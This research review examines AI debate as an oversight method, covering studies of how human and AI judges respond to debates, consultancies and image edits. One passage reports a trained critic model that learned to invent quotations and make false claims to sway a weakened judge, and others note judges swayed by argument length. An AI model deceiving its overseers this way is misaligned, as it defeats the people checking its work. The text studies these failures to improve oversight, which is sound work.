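A judge can use an image and still miss much of what is in it. In *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) gave nine judges a written chain of reasoning with one false claim about an image, such as the height of a bar. They then edited the image to make the claim true. A judge that had read the relevant detail should change its verdict. On the two datasets with the most reliable edits, the typical judge did so for only 54% of the edits to details it could otherwise read.

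Khanbayov and Kurban show that most of these judges used the image as well as the text. They gave each judge the original image and tested whether it scored correct reasoning above the version with the false claim. A judge that did not use the image would do this at most half the time, and the judges did better than that in 27 of 36 combinations of judge and dataset. The judge Llama-3.2-Vision detected the false claim in all 22 cases from one dataset, yet never changed its verdict when the image changed.

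Their results also make tests with blank images harder to interpret. Four commercial judges changed their verdict 77% of the time when the image was blank, but only 57% of the time when it was replaced with an unrelated image. Four open-weight judges showed the opposite pattern, changing their verdict 24% of the time with a blank image and 41% with an unrelated one. A change of verdict after blanking may therefore show only that the judge detected a missing image. This objection applies less to the test by Cai and colleagues, which measured how well judges separated right answers from wrong ones, because detecting that an image is present would not help with that.

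Researchers disagree about why a judge fails to respond to an edit. Khanbayov and Kurban cite some studies in which models do not perceive the change, and others in which they perceive it but rely on their expectations instead. In a debate, an opponent who points to the bar could help a judge that sees its height while relying on expectations, but would do little for one that cannot see the height.

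Eight of the nine judges belonged to an older generation of models. The newest, Gemini 3.5 Flash, responded most reliably to the edits. It scored 0.70 on a scale where 0 means its verdicts do not depend on the image and 1 means they follow every relevant change. Reading images more accurately should leave fewer misreadings for debate to correct, but it also raises the judge's accuracy when answering alone.

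### Discussion among vision models

*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested discussion between models on seven text and six image benchmarks. The image questions covered general knowledge, mathematics, medicine and visual puzzles. All participants saw the image, as in the MMMU test. Unlike in debate before a judge, the researchers did not assign one side the correct answer and the other a wrong one, and no weaker model had to choose between them.

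The study compared two kinds of discussion. In the collaborative kind, three models exchanged answers and reasoning as equals, which is the usual setup. In one version of this, each model approached the problem differently. In the adversarial kind, one model took an affirmative role and another took a negative role that required it to challenge the first.

Collaborative discussion did better than adversarial discussion on both text and images, with a wider gap on images. The version in which models take different approaches was among the best methods on images, but on text it often did worse than a single model. With GPT-4o-mini, for example, it averaged 64.9% on the text benchmarks, against 66.2% for a single direct answer. Li and colleagues conclude that multiple perspectives help with images but help little or not at all with text. This may be because models that approach a picture differently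 notice different things in it, but all read a written question in much the same way.

The adversarial protocol resembles judged debate more closely, so its poor results are a mild warning about judged debate. They are less informative about supervision, because the participants were equally capable and a model required to challenge an answer may persuade another model to abandon a correct one. Most of the models were also small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

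More rounds of debate helped little, as in the experiments with text. The models tended to reinforce one another's errors instead of correcting them. Even when one model had reasoned correctly, the step that combined their answers often failed to select that reasoning.

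## How the judge's own reasoning limits the gain

A judge can fail to use a good argument, as Li and colleagues' groups of vision models sometimes did. If the judge already has the question and all the inputs, a debate can raise its accuracy only by changing its answers to questions it would otherwise get wrong.

### What a judge has to do

In a puzzle modeled on the logic benchmark PrOntoQA, the rules are that Fae is a cat, every cat is a carnivore, carnivores are not herbivorous, and every cow is herbivorous. The question is whether Fae is herbivorous. Alice, defending yes, argues that Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores, and carnivores are herbivorous. Bob, defending no, replies that Alice dropped the word "not" from the third rule. Suppose the judge made the same mistake when it first read the puzzle and answered yes.

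To gain from this debate, the judge has to accept that its first answer may be wrong. It then has to follow both arguments closely enough to see that they differ on the third rule, look that rule up, and change its answer to no. On a puzzle where its first answer was right, it has to do the same work and keep its answer.

If the judge explains its verdict, a reader can often see where it went wrong. A judge that never doubted its first answer repeats its original reasoning, still leaving out the "not", and doesn't mention Bob's correction. A judge that lost track of the arguments may write that both debaters agree Fae is a carnivore, so the answer must be yes. One that understood the dispute but didn't check it might call Alice's case more thorough because she cited three rules and Bob only one. Another judge might look up the rule, agree with Bob about it, and still answer yes. A judge might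 also start with the correct answer, no, and switch to yes because Alice sounds confident.

False claims can mislead a judge even when it could easily check them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model to play both sides of debates about competition-style maths problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which a model's ratings replace people's.) Alice wrote a solution, Bob criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether Alice's final answer was right. In one version, the researchers handicapped the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob then learned to invent quotations and to claim falsely that Alice had misread the problem. These bluffs easily swayed the judge, even though it could see the problem and the solution. Some of the judges that Elasky and colleagues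 tested also checked far less once a critic had spoken.

Even finding a real flaw may not settle the question. In the puzzle about Fae, correcting the third rule gives the answer, but a solution to a maths problem can contain a mistake and still end with the right number. A judge that has confirmed Bob's criticism may therefore have to solve the problem itself to know whether Alice's answer is wrong. Kenton and colleagues (2026) point out that this removes some of the advantage that debate has in theory, where the judge only has to check one small step.

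### The break-even condition

Write p for the judge's accuracy alone (b in earlier formulas), r for the repair rate and h for the harm rate. The judge is right after the debate if it started right and stayed right, or started wrong and changed, so its accuracy is

p(1 − h) + (1 − p)r.

As before, debate helps only if

r/h > p/(1 − p).

The condition is arithmetic, so it holds regardless of how judges think or how good the debaters are. The table shows it applied to two judges, both with a repair rate of 50%.

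| Accuracy alone | r/h must exceed | Accuracy after debate if h = 5% | Accuracy after debate if h = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 72.5% | 70% |
| 85% | 5.7 | 88.25% | 84% |

The judge that starts at 85% has 17 right answers for every three wrong ones, so raising its harm rate from 5% to 10% turns a gain of 3.25 points into a loss of one point. For the judge that starts at 50%, the same change only reduces the gain from 22.5 points to 20.

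Two of the AI judges that Carro and colleagues tested were about 85% accurate before reading debates. Afterward, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop that was not statistically significant. GPT-5.2 must therefore have corrected at least 37% of its wrong answers, and more if it also abandoned some right ones. Claude Sonnet 4 must have abandoned at least 7% of its right answers, or 16% if it also corrected half of its wrong ones.

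By Bayes' rule, a judge that is 85% sure of its answer should change it only if the transcript is more than 5.7 times as likely when the other answer is right as when its own is. Few debates may be that convincing. Suppose a judge with no prior opinion would pick the right side 69% of the time from the transcripts, and the strength of the evidence is normally distributed across debates. A judge that is 85% sure of every answer and weighs each transcript perfectly would then raise its accuracy only from 85% to about 85.5%.

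A judge can gain much more if it knows which of its answers are guesses. Suppose it is certain of 70% of its answers, and right about them, and guesses between two options on the rest. Its accuracy alone is again 85%. But it can ignore the debates on the questions it is certain about and follow them on the others, which raises its accuracy to 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.69, or about 91%. With equally good debates, its gain is more than ten times as large.

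Khan and colleagues measured GPT-4-Turbo's confidence as a judge by the probabilities it gave the two answers, and found it overconfident in debates about stories it couldn't see. In 25% of cases, it was more than 98% confident in a verdict that it reversed when the two answers swapped places. A judge that is 98% sure should change its answer only for evidence that favors the other answer by more than 49 to 1, so an overconfident judge will reject many good arguments.

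### Twenty-four debates that the judge got wrong

To find out why debates failed in their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues read 24 complete debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro had picked the wrong answer. Half were about PrOntoQA puzzles and half about TruthfulQA questions.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | PrOntoQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| The judge made a logical error | 11 | 1 |
| The judge was inattentive | 0 | 2 |
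| The honest debater argued badly | 1 | 2 |
| The question was ambiguous | 0 | 6 |
| The judge needed outside information | 0 | 1 |

In the PrOntoQA debates, the honest debater often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not use that information. Better debaters would not have helped much in those cases, since the correct objection was already in the transcript.

The TruthfulQA errors were more varied. In the six debates about ambiguous questions, the dishonest debater interpreted the question in a way that supported its answer. In the two where the judge was inattentive, the dishonest debater got the judge to focus on only part of the question. A judge with better logic might have avoided only one of the 12 errors.

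When human judges in Khan and colleagues' study got debates about hidden stories wrong, the main problem was instead the honest debater's choice of quotations. The judge's inattentiveness contributed to 25% of these errors and invalid logic to only 2%. This fits the idea that the debaters limit accuracy when only they have the evidence, and that the judge limits it when everyone does. However, the two studies also used different judges and subjects, with people judging stories in one and a model judging logic puzzles and general knowledge in the other.

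The 24 debates are also a selective sample. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the strongest of the four judges and the same model as the debaters, so a weaker judge might fail for other reasons. In a pure logic puzzle, a wrong verdict almost certainly involves a logical error, which makes 11 out of 12 less surprising. With only 12 cases, the true share could be from about 62% to nearly 100%.

Reading only the failures leaves out debates in which the judge used the honest debater's objection. If honest debaters name the flaw in almost every PrOntoQA debate, they also name it in most of the failures, even if naming it usually leads the judge to the correct verdict. The analysis also doesn't separate mistakes that the debate failed to correct from mistakes that it caused. Fixing both problems would require recording the judge's answer before each debate and reading a random sample of all the transcripts, including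 those with correct verdicts.

### Knowing the truth and convincing the judge

An experiment in the 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues comes closer to isolating the judge's effect. The researchers kept Alice's solutions fixed and trained Bob with the correct answers in two ways. Bob learned to classify the solutions accurately as right or wrong. But Bob improved only slowly when trained to convince the weaker judge of the true verdict, supporting Alice when she was right and refuting her when she was wrong.

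The model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but had much more trouble getting the judge to agree. The researchers suggest that the judge was stubborn or that its verdicts were too noisy to learn from. A stubborn judge has a low repair rate whatever the debater says. If the verdicts are noisy, the judge may still respond to good arguments on average, but too erratically for the debater to tell which ones worked.

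Averaging several verdicts reduces noise but does not make a judge less likely to stick to its initial view. There is some evidence of noise in an earlier model, GPT-4-Turbo. When Khan and colleagues had it judge each hidden-story debate several times and took the majority verdict, its accuracy rose by four points. Using more than three votes brought no further gain.

The researchers capped Bob's criticisms in the maths debates at 50 to 150 words, depending on the experiment. This restricted what the judge could learn, and may also have reduced the gain from debate. They acknowledge that a critic may need more space to explain a subtle error. But in debates without a limit, Bob wrote at great length and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer arguments.

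The handicapped judge in these experiments benefited more from an extra round than the normal judge did. When it read only Alice's solution, its verdicts soon became unreliable as Alice learned to exploit it. They stayed reliable for longer with Bob's criticism, and for longer still when Alice could reply. The normal judge gained nothing from Alice's reply. This fits the break-even condition, since a judge that makes more mistakes has more to gain. But weakening a judge also makes it worse at using what debate adds. When both judges read a solution and one criticism, the handicapped judge was still much less reliable than the normal one.

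### Ignoring the debate

Judges may also gain little from a debate because they largely ignore it. Khan and colleagues point out that a judge with the same knowledge as the debaters can rely on its own expertise and "disregard the debate transcript entirely". A judge that has not read the story would have to guess if it ignored the transcript.

If a judge ignores every transcript, its repair and harm rates are both zero and its accuracy stays at p. If it ignores a random half of them, debate has half the effect. Inattention can therefore explain why debate makes no difference, but not why it lowers accuracy, as it did when Gemini 1.5 Pro judged closed questions. That judge must have responded to some of the debates, and changed more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right.

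Ignoring the debate can also be sensible. If a judge would be right 85% of the time on its own and 75% of the time using only the transcript, it does better to keep its own answer unless it has a particular reason to doubt it. But a judge's own answers are least reliable on the questions where it needs the debate.

A researcher could test whether the judge uses the debaters' arguments by giving it the same question with two transcripts. The honest debater names the decisive flaw in one transcript and argues at the same length without naming it in the other. If the judge's verdicts hardly differ, it is not using the argument. If they differ but its average accuracy is no higher than without a debate, it is using arguments, but bad ones also mislead it.

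### Reasoning before the verdict

In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues were surprised to find that having a debate judge reason step by step before choosing, a technique called chain of thought, usually made no difference or lowered accuracy.

They suggest that a weaker judge may disregard the debaters' reasoning, which may be better, after writing out its own. In the puzzle about Fae, such a judge would work through the rules again, leave out the same "not", and become more committed to its mistake.

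One reason to doubt this explanation is that the prompt told the judge to consider the strengths and weaknesses of the debaters' arguments, so a judge that followed it would have given them more attention. Another is that reasoning at length might just give a weak judge more chances to make a mistake. In direct answering, where there are no arguments to disregard, chain of thought should do less harm if the problem is distraction from the debate, but about as much if weak judges just reason badly.

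The result may also be out of date. The handicapped judge in the 2026 maths debates was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with its reasoning switched off, and it was much less reliable than the same model reasoning normally. This suggests that reasoning helps newer judges, but the researchers also shortened the judge's responses, so either change could have been responsible. A judge that reasons well before its verdict may also gain accuracy mainly by solving the problem itself, in which case its improvement would not be evidence that debate had helped.

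### Are judges trained for the wrong task?

Kenton and colleagues also suggested in 2024 that models have more practice at answering questions than at judging debates. If this is why debate adds little, a modest amount of training on debates could remove the limit.

In an early test, Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from debates between people about stories hidden from the judge. When they trained it to give only the correct answer, its accuracy rose to about the level of Claude 2.1, a stronger judge. When they trained it to imitate reasoning written by human judges, its accuracy fell. They think that weighing arguments is hard for models, and that copying human reasoning made it harder to learn. Putting two to four solved examples in the prompt raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by up to six points but lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's.

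These results show that practice can improve a judge, but the judges had not read the stories. Without a debate they could only have guessed, so training could hardly have improved their direct answers. Training could improve the direct answers of a judge that sees the same inputs as the debaters, because a judge that trains on chemistry debates with the correct answers attached may also learn chemistry. Suppose training on debates raises a judge's accuracy after debate from 80% to 86%, and training on the same questions without debates raises the accuracy of its direct answers from 80% to 85%. The debates would then account for only one point of the six-point gain.

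Later work supports this hypothesis only indirectly. Liu and colleagues found that small models discussed questions more productively after learning to choose between conflicting solutions. In the 2026 maths experiments, Bob trained on correct answers and quickly learned to evaluate Alice's solutions. But Bob judged solutions rather than debates, and neither study compared a trained debate judge with an equally trained model that answered alone. The hypothesis remains plausible but has not been tested when the judge and debaters see the same inputs.

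### Mistakes that judge and debaters share

A judge can also fail to learn from a debater because both make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much the mistakes of different models overlap. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that would be expected by chance:

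κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option, averaged over all questions. Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and a κ of 1 means they always agree.

Suppose a judge is right on 80% of two-option questions and the debaters' model on 90%. If their errors were independent, the two would agree on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74% of the questions, and the debaters' model would be right on 90% of those the judge got wrong. If κ is 0.5, they agree on 87%, halfway between 74% and 100%. The debaters' model is then right and the judge wrong on 11.5% of all questions, which is only 57.5% of the judge's mistakes.

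If debaters can correct only mistakes they don't make themselves, the highest possible repair rate falls from 90% to 57.5%. It falls close to zero when the judge is the same model as the debaters. This is only a rough limit, because a debater assigned the right answer may find a good argument for it even if it would have chosen the wrong one. But it helps explain why judges gain so little from debates between copies of themselves.

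Goel and colleagues also tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges, working without an answer key, marked 39 models' answers to 8,707 hard questions. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were more similar to their own, even after adjusting for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test, which has an answer key, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

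Part of this effect can occur without favouritism. A judge without an answer key relies on its own knowledge, so it will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. In a debate between two copies of one model, a preference for that model's style would help both sides equally, but a misconception that the judge shares with the debaters would help only the side defending the wrong answer, because its argument would sound right to the judge.

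Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models on two benchmarks and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If that trend has continued, better debaters may offer fewer new points to an equally good judge. However, the study compared models of similar accuracy, whereas debate is meant for a weak judge and strong debaters, which may share fewer mistakes. The results are also correlations, and showing that similarity itself harms oversight would require making a model less similar without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. The study did not test debate because its measure works on multiple-choice answers, not free text.

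A direct test would compare equally accurate judges with different κ relative to the debaters, to see whether the less similar judges gained more from debate. Results from Carro and colleagues are weak evidence that they might. Panels of seven AI judges drawn from five different models became more accurate when they discussed a debate, while panels of seven copies of one model did not. But the judges on the mixed panels also had different personas, so the variety of models may not have been the cause.

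## How human judges compare with AI judges

Most judges in experiments with shared inputs have been language models, and many of them failed to use arguments they could have checked. Only a few experiments have tested whether people do better when they can see everything the debaters see.

### Readers with little time

The earliest evidence comes from the two studies of people who had too little time to read a whole story. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, 14 professional writers read the stories in full and wrote short arguments for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, each with one to three extracts from the text. Writers earned 10 cents each time a judge picked a right answer they had defended and 50 cents each time a judge picked a wrong one, which gave them a reason to make misleading arguments persuasive. The judges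 were 194 crowdworkers who had 90 seconds per question and could open the story. Some also saw the extracts, and others saw both the extracts and the arguments.

About half the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, judges were 68.0% accurate with the story alone, 73.3% with the extracts, and 71.7% with the extracts and the arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the remaining questions, so the extracts helped but adding the arguments did not. Judges were also slightly more likely to choose an answer with a longer argument, although arguments for right answers were no longer than those for wrong ones.

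The writers had worked separately and could not answer each other, so Parrish and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments. They kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot, gave them five minutes per judgment and let them abstain. After the counter-arguments, judges who saw arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, compared with 74.8% and 17.5% for judges who saw only the story and the extracts. When the pay scheme rewarded abstaining more generously, the two groups did almost equally well. None of these differences was significant. Poor writing is unlikely to explain why the arguments didn't help, since the researchers rated them above 7 out of 10 on average and found that most counter-arguments addressed the argument they were meant to answer.

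Both studies measured what arguments add for a judge who already has the main evidence, and neither detected a benefit. This fits the experiments in which people judged debates about a story they couldn't read, where most of the benefit came from quotations.

### A chat assistant instead of debaters

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) showed, without using debate, that a model can help people a great deal on questions they can read in full. Participants answered 100 four-option MMLU questions with a chat assistant, then another 100 without it. The assistant did not have to defend an assigned answer. Participants could ask it anything and restart the conversation whenever they suspected that its earlier replies had led it into a mistake.

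| | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% |
| Assistant alone, asked directly | 57.2% |
| Assistant alone, best method of prompting | 65.6% |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% |

Just copying the assistant would have given the people about 66% at most, and they scored higher. They learned to trust its facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some checked whether it contradicted itself by asking about each option as a separate true-or-false question, restarting in between. Someone reading a finished debate can't do any of this.

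The result comes from only four people. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth, who scored 84% without help, because the experiment was meant for people who knew less than the model. They also showed participants the correct answer after every question, which helped participants learn which tactics worked. Someone overseeing a superhuman system would not have those answers. The participants' confidence also rose from 54% to 80%, a faster rise than in their accuracy.

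### Debates about little-known science and technology

Carro and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of human and AI judges. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as exascale computers and mirror-image molecules, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement in each pair. They took the true statements from specialist sources but did not have experts check the pairs.

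Each false statement fits a broader false belief, such as the belief that nobody has managed to build a supersonic aircraft that flies reliably. In one pair on this topic, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market. The false statement is that the government funded research and then concluded that such flights were not viable.

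Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds, with at most 100 words a turn. Neither had a document that the judge lacked. In the debate about supersonic flight, the first debater cites Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976. The second replies that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. The first debater is telling the judge a fact they may not know, so the debaters' advantage is mainly that they know more.

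The study collected 507 judgments, each from a different person recruited online. Participants first said which broad belief they held, then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence. After the debate or consultancy, they chose again. The researchers kept the numbers of people with true and false broad beliefs roughly equal.

In the main result, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028 after correction for multiple comparisons) among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again on their own. Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Two more groups read a debate and gave a second answer before discussing it, either with other people or with two AI judges. The table shows the reversals in all four groups as repair and harm rates.

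| Condition | People | Before | After | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Debate, before talking to people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 of 61 (34%) | 7 of 66 (11%) |
| Debate, before talking to people's AI counterparts | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 of 52 (35%) | 14 of 53 (26%) |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

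Consultancy corrected at least as large a share of human judges' wrong answers as debate did, but it failed because it also made them abandon 44% of their correct answers. It raised their confidence by 16 points, compared with 10 for debate.

Discussing the debate with other people then made almost no difference to accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Voting looked better, because when the researchers put people who had read the same debate into groups of three, the majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it.

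### How solid is the human gain?

The 16-point gain looks less impressive given that the group started at 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing. People with the false broad belief had scored only 20.0%, because the false statements were written to appeal to them. If all 92 people had chosen their second answer by coin toss, their accuracy would still have risen by almost nine points on average, more than half the observed gain.

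The final score of 57.6% is 7.6 points above chance. With 92 people, the 95% margin of error is about ten points either way, and random guessing would produce a score at least this far from 50% about one time in six. The significance test doesn't show that the final score beats chance, because it only tests whether more answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong. If most people began with the wrong answer, random answers would also produce more changes from wrong to right.

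But the individual changes don't look random. If people had guessed again at random, about half of the 38 who started with the right answer would have switched, but only 4 did. Of the 23 people who changed their minds, 19 (83%) moved to the true statement, compared with the 59% expected from random guessing.

The two groups that went on to a discussion provide better evidence, because they started slightly above 50% and random answering could not have raised their scores. Across the 324 people in all three debate groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with a repair rate of 35% and a harm rate of 16%. The final accuracy has a margin of error of five to six points, or a little more if people who judged the same claim tended to make the same mistakes. The combined gain of about ten points is probably a better estimate of what the debates did than the 16 points from the first group alone.

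Something other than the debates may explain the improvement, because no group answered twice without a debate or a consultancy in between. People may improve simply by thinking again. The opening question about their broad belief may also have pulled their first answer towards that belief, with the effect fading by the second. The consultancy group isn't an adequate control, because its members heard from an advocate who was wrong half the time. A group that read a neutral text of the same length would be a better control. A group that read only the facts the debaters mentioned would also show whether the arguments mattered, as the extracts-only condition did for reading comprehension.

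Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate improved answers to a different question on the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% on the question asked before the debate and 58.4% on the one asked afterwards, which was not significantly above chance.

People were more often right when they were highly confident. In a combined sample from the debate and discussion conditions, 61.3% of answers after the debate were correct. Of the answers given with at least 85% confidence, 75.0% were correct, but these made up little more than a quarter of the sample.

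### AI judges on the same claims

The researchers gave the same debates to five commercial models. The models had no assigned beliefs and, like the human judges, answered once before each debate and once after it.

| Judge | Before | After | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |
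| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |

Only GPT-5.2's gain was significant (p = .044). Claude Sonnet 4's loss was close to significant (p = .068), and consultancy lowered Claude's accuracy by a similar amount, from 84.4% to 76.6%. The repair rates are rough because they are based on 14 to 30 mistakes per judge, and each claim appears twice with the arguments in opposite orders.

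Together, the five models corrected 42 of their 115 wrong answers, or 37%, about the same as the people's 35%. They abandoned 41 of their 865 right answers, or 5%, while the people abandoned 16% of theirs. By these measures, the models used the debates at least as well as the people did. They gained almost nothing overall because they started with more than seven right answers for every wrong one, so abandoning even 5% of the right answers nearly cancelled out the corrections. A judge that started at 85% accuracy and changed its answers at the people's combined rates would lose about eight points.

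Carro and colleagues conclude that people correct their judgments through debate and weaker AI models do not. Their data support a narrower claim, because people started out knowing much less about these topics than the models did and so had more room to improve. Many of the facts were probably in the models' training data. The calculation for a judge starting at 85% assumes that people who knew more would be just as easy to talk out of a right answer, which may not be true.

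To make the AI judges start out more like the human judges, the researchers instructed half of them to hold the true broad belief and half the false one. This lowered their initial accuracy to between 50% and 54%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by ten points and GPT-4o's by seven. Both gains were significant and similar to those of the human judges. The accuracy of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 changed by less than two points.

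But a model instructed to hold a false belief is a poor substitute for a person who actually holds one. The judges were instructed to take the assigned belief into account and ignore their general knowledge, but also to change their minds if the debate gave them good enough reasons. When GPT-5.2 was assigned the false belief, its accuracy fell from 16.7% before the debates to 5.6% after them. It may have been following the instruction to hold that belief more closely, rather than finding the false side convincing.

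### Small open models

Three small open models did badly without any assigned belief. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 74.4% to 62.8%, Qwen2.5-7B from 68.2% to 58.6%, and Gemma 3 4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Only Gemma's drop was significant.

Much of the lost accuracy came from the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. Gemma's figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Gemma therefore picked the first argument 68% of the time when it was true and 73% of the time when it was false, so its verdicts depended on position and hardly at all on which side was right. With assigned beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect.

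The size of the capability gap between judge and debater doesn't easily explain the difference between people and models in these results. The researchers suggest that debate works best when the gap is neither very small nor very large. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debater in capability to benefit, and the small models may be too weak to evaluate its arguments. But the people, who presumably knew the least, did benefit. The ability to follow an argument probably matters separately from knowledge of the subject, and people can follow arguments about subjects they don't know.

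### Claims people already have opinions about

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people already have firm views. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics. Both groups judged debates and consultancies by GPT-4o, with 448 sessions of each, and could question the models in every round.

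Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Random answering cannot explain the gain from debate, because it would have lowered a score of 63%. Mainstream and sceptical judges both gained about seven points from debate. Consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to about 56% but raised sceptical judges' accuracy by five points.

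People changed their answers in the same pattern as on the little-known topics. After debates, they corrected about 45% of their wrong answers and abandoned about 15% of their right ones. After consultancies, they corrected about 46% of their wrong answers and abandoned 31% of their right ones. In both experiments, the second debater helped mainly by keeping people from giving up right answers.

This is weaker evidence about shared inputs, because Rahman and colleagues gave the debaters reference sources to cite, and some of the gain may have come from debaters passing on evidence the judges had not seen. Each person also judged several claims, so the sessions are not independent, and again there was no control group that answered twice without hearing from a model.

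AI judges without assigned personas did about as well as people after reading debates on these claims. GPT-4o scored 69.8% and Qwen2.5-7B 70.7%. Giving GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of the human participants raised its score to as much as 78.5%. All these judges did better with debate than with consultancy, but that comparison does not show how well they would have done alone.

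### Is the truth easier to argue for?

Unlike a debater, a single adviser has no opponent who can refute a lie, so any advantage for the truth would have to come from the argument itself or from what the listener knows.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that advisers were little more persuasive when defending the correct answer than when defending the wrong one. In four experiments, people answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to defend one of the answers. Defending the correct answer made models more persuasive only when the person was already very confident in their first answer. When the model stated an answer without a conversation, correct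 answers were no more persuasive than wrong ones.

People also didn't learn to distrust an adviser that was always wrong unless they saw the correct answers. With this feedback, consistently helpful models persuaded people 67% of the time and consistently unhelpful ones 21%. Without it, helpful models persuaded them 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48%. This makes the feedback in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues look more important, although accuracy there barely improved between the first and second halves of the task.

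In the COVID-19 consultancies, consultants were more persuasive when they defended the right answer. Those defending the right answer persuaded 75% of the people who had started out wrong, but those defending the wrong answer still persuaded 51% of the people who had started out right. The reference sources may explain why Jones and colleagues got different results, since the sources probably gave consultants on the right side better evidence to cite.

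AI judges can also favour the wrong side when they discuss a debate among themselves. Carro and colleagues tested panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. When outvoted, judges instructed to hold the true belief gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time, while judges with the false belief corrected a wrong answer only 8.6% of the time. The pattern reversed on panels of mixed models with different personas, where the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%.

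## When debate helps although nothing is hidden

A judge can have similar average accuracy under two protocols but make different mistakes. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, when the stronger model chose which answer to defend, judges rejected its wrong choices far more often in debate than in consultancy, but accepted its correct ones somewhat less often.

In the earlier illustration, the judge accepts 95% of a consultant's choices, whether right or wrong. After a debate, it accepts 85% of the right choices and 50% of the wrong ones. If the model is trained with a reward of 1 when the judge accepts its answer and 0 otherwise, right and wrong answers receive the same reward on average in consultancy, but right answers receive 0.35 more in debate.

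Judges also caught fewer wrong answers when the consultant had chosen them than when the experimenters had assigned them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average. If so, experiments with assigned sides overstate how well a judge would catch the model's real mistakes.

Kenton and colleagues proposed another version in which both debaters freely choose which answer to defend and may choose the same one. Elasky and colleagues tested a similar setup, and their results are the clearest case of debate helping weaker AI judges who see everything the debaters see.

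### A critic that may agree

In these experiments, one copy of the stronger model, the proposer, writes an answer to a problem. A second copy, the critic, reads the answer and says whether it agrees and why. The two then argue for two rounds without changing their positions. A weaker judge model, which sees the full problem, the answer and the transcript, labels the answer correct or incorrect. Under its instructions, the critic wins by endorsing a correct answer and loses by rejecting one, so it has no incentive to invent objections.

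The problems were 976 competitive programming tasks from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A program is correct if it passes a set of hidden tests, and a puzzle answer is correct if the predicted grid matches the solution exactly.

Elasky and colleagues mainly compared debate with a consultancy in which the proposer defends its own answer and there is no critic. This is a fairer baseline than a consultancy with assigned sides. They also had the judge label the answer without any speeches, which is the condition closest to direct answering because the judge decides without help.

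### Macro-F1

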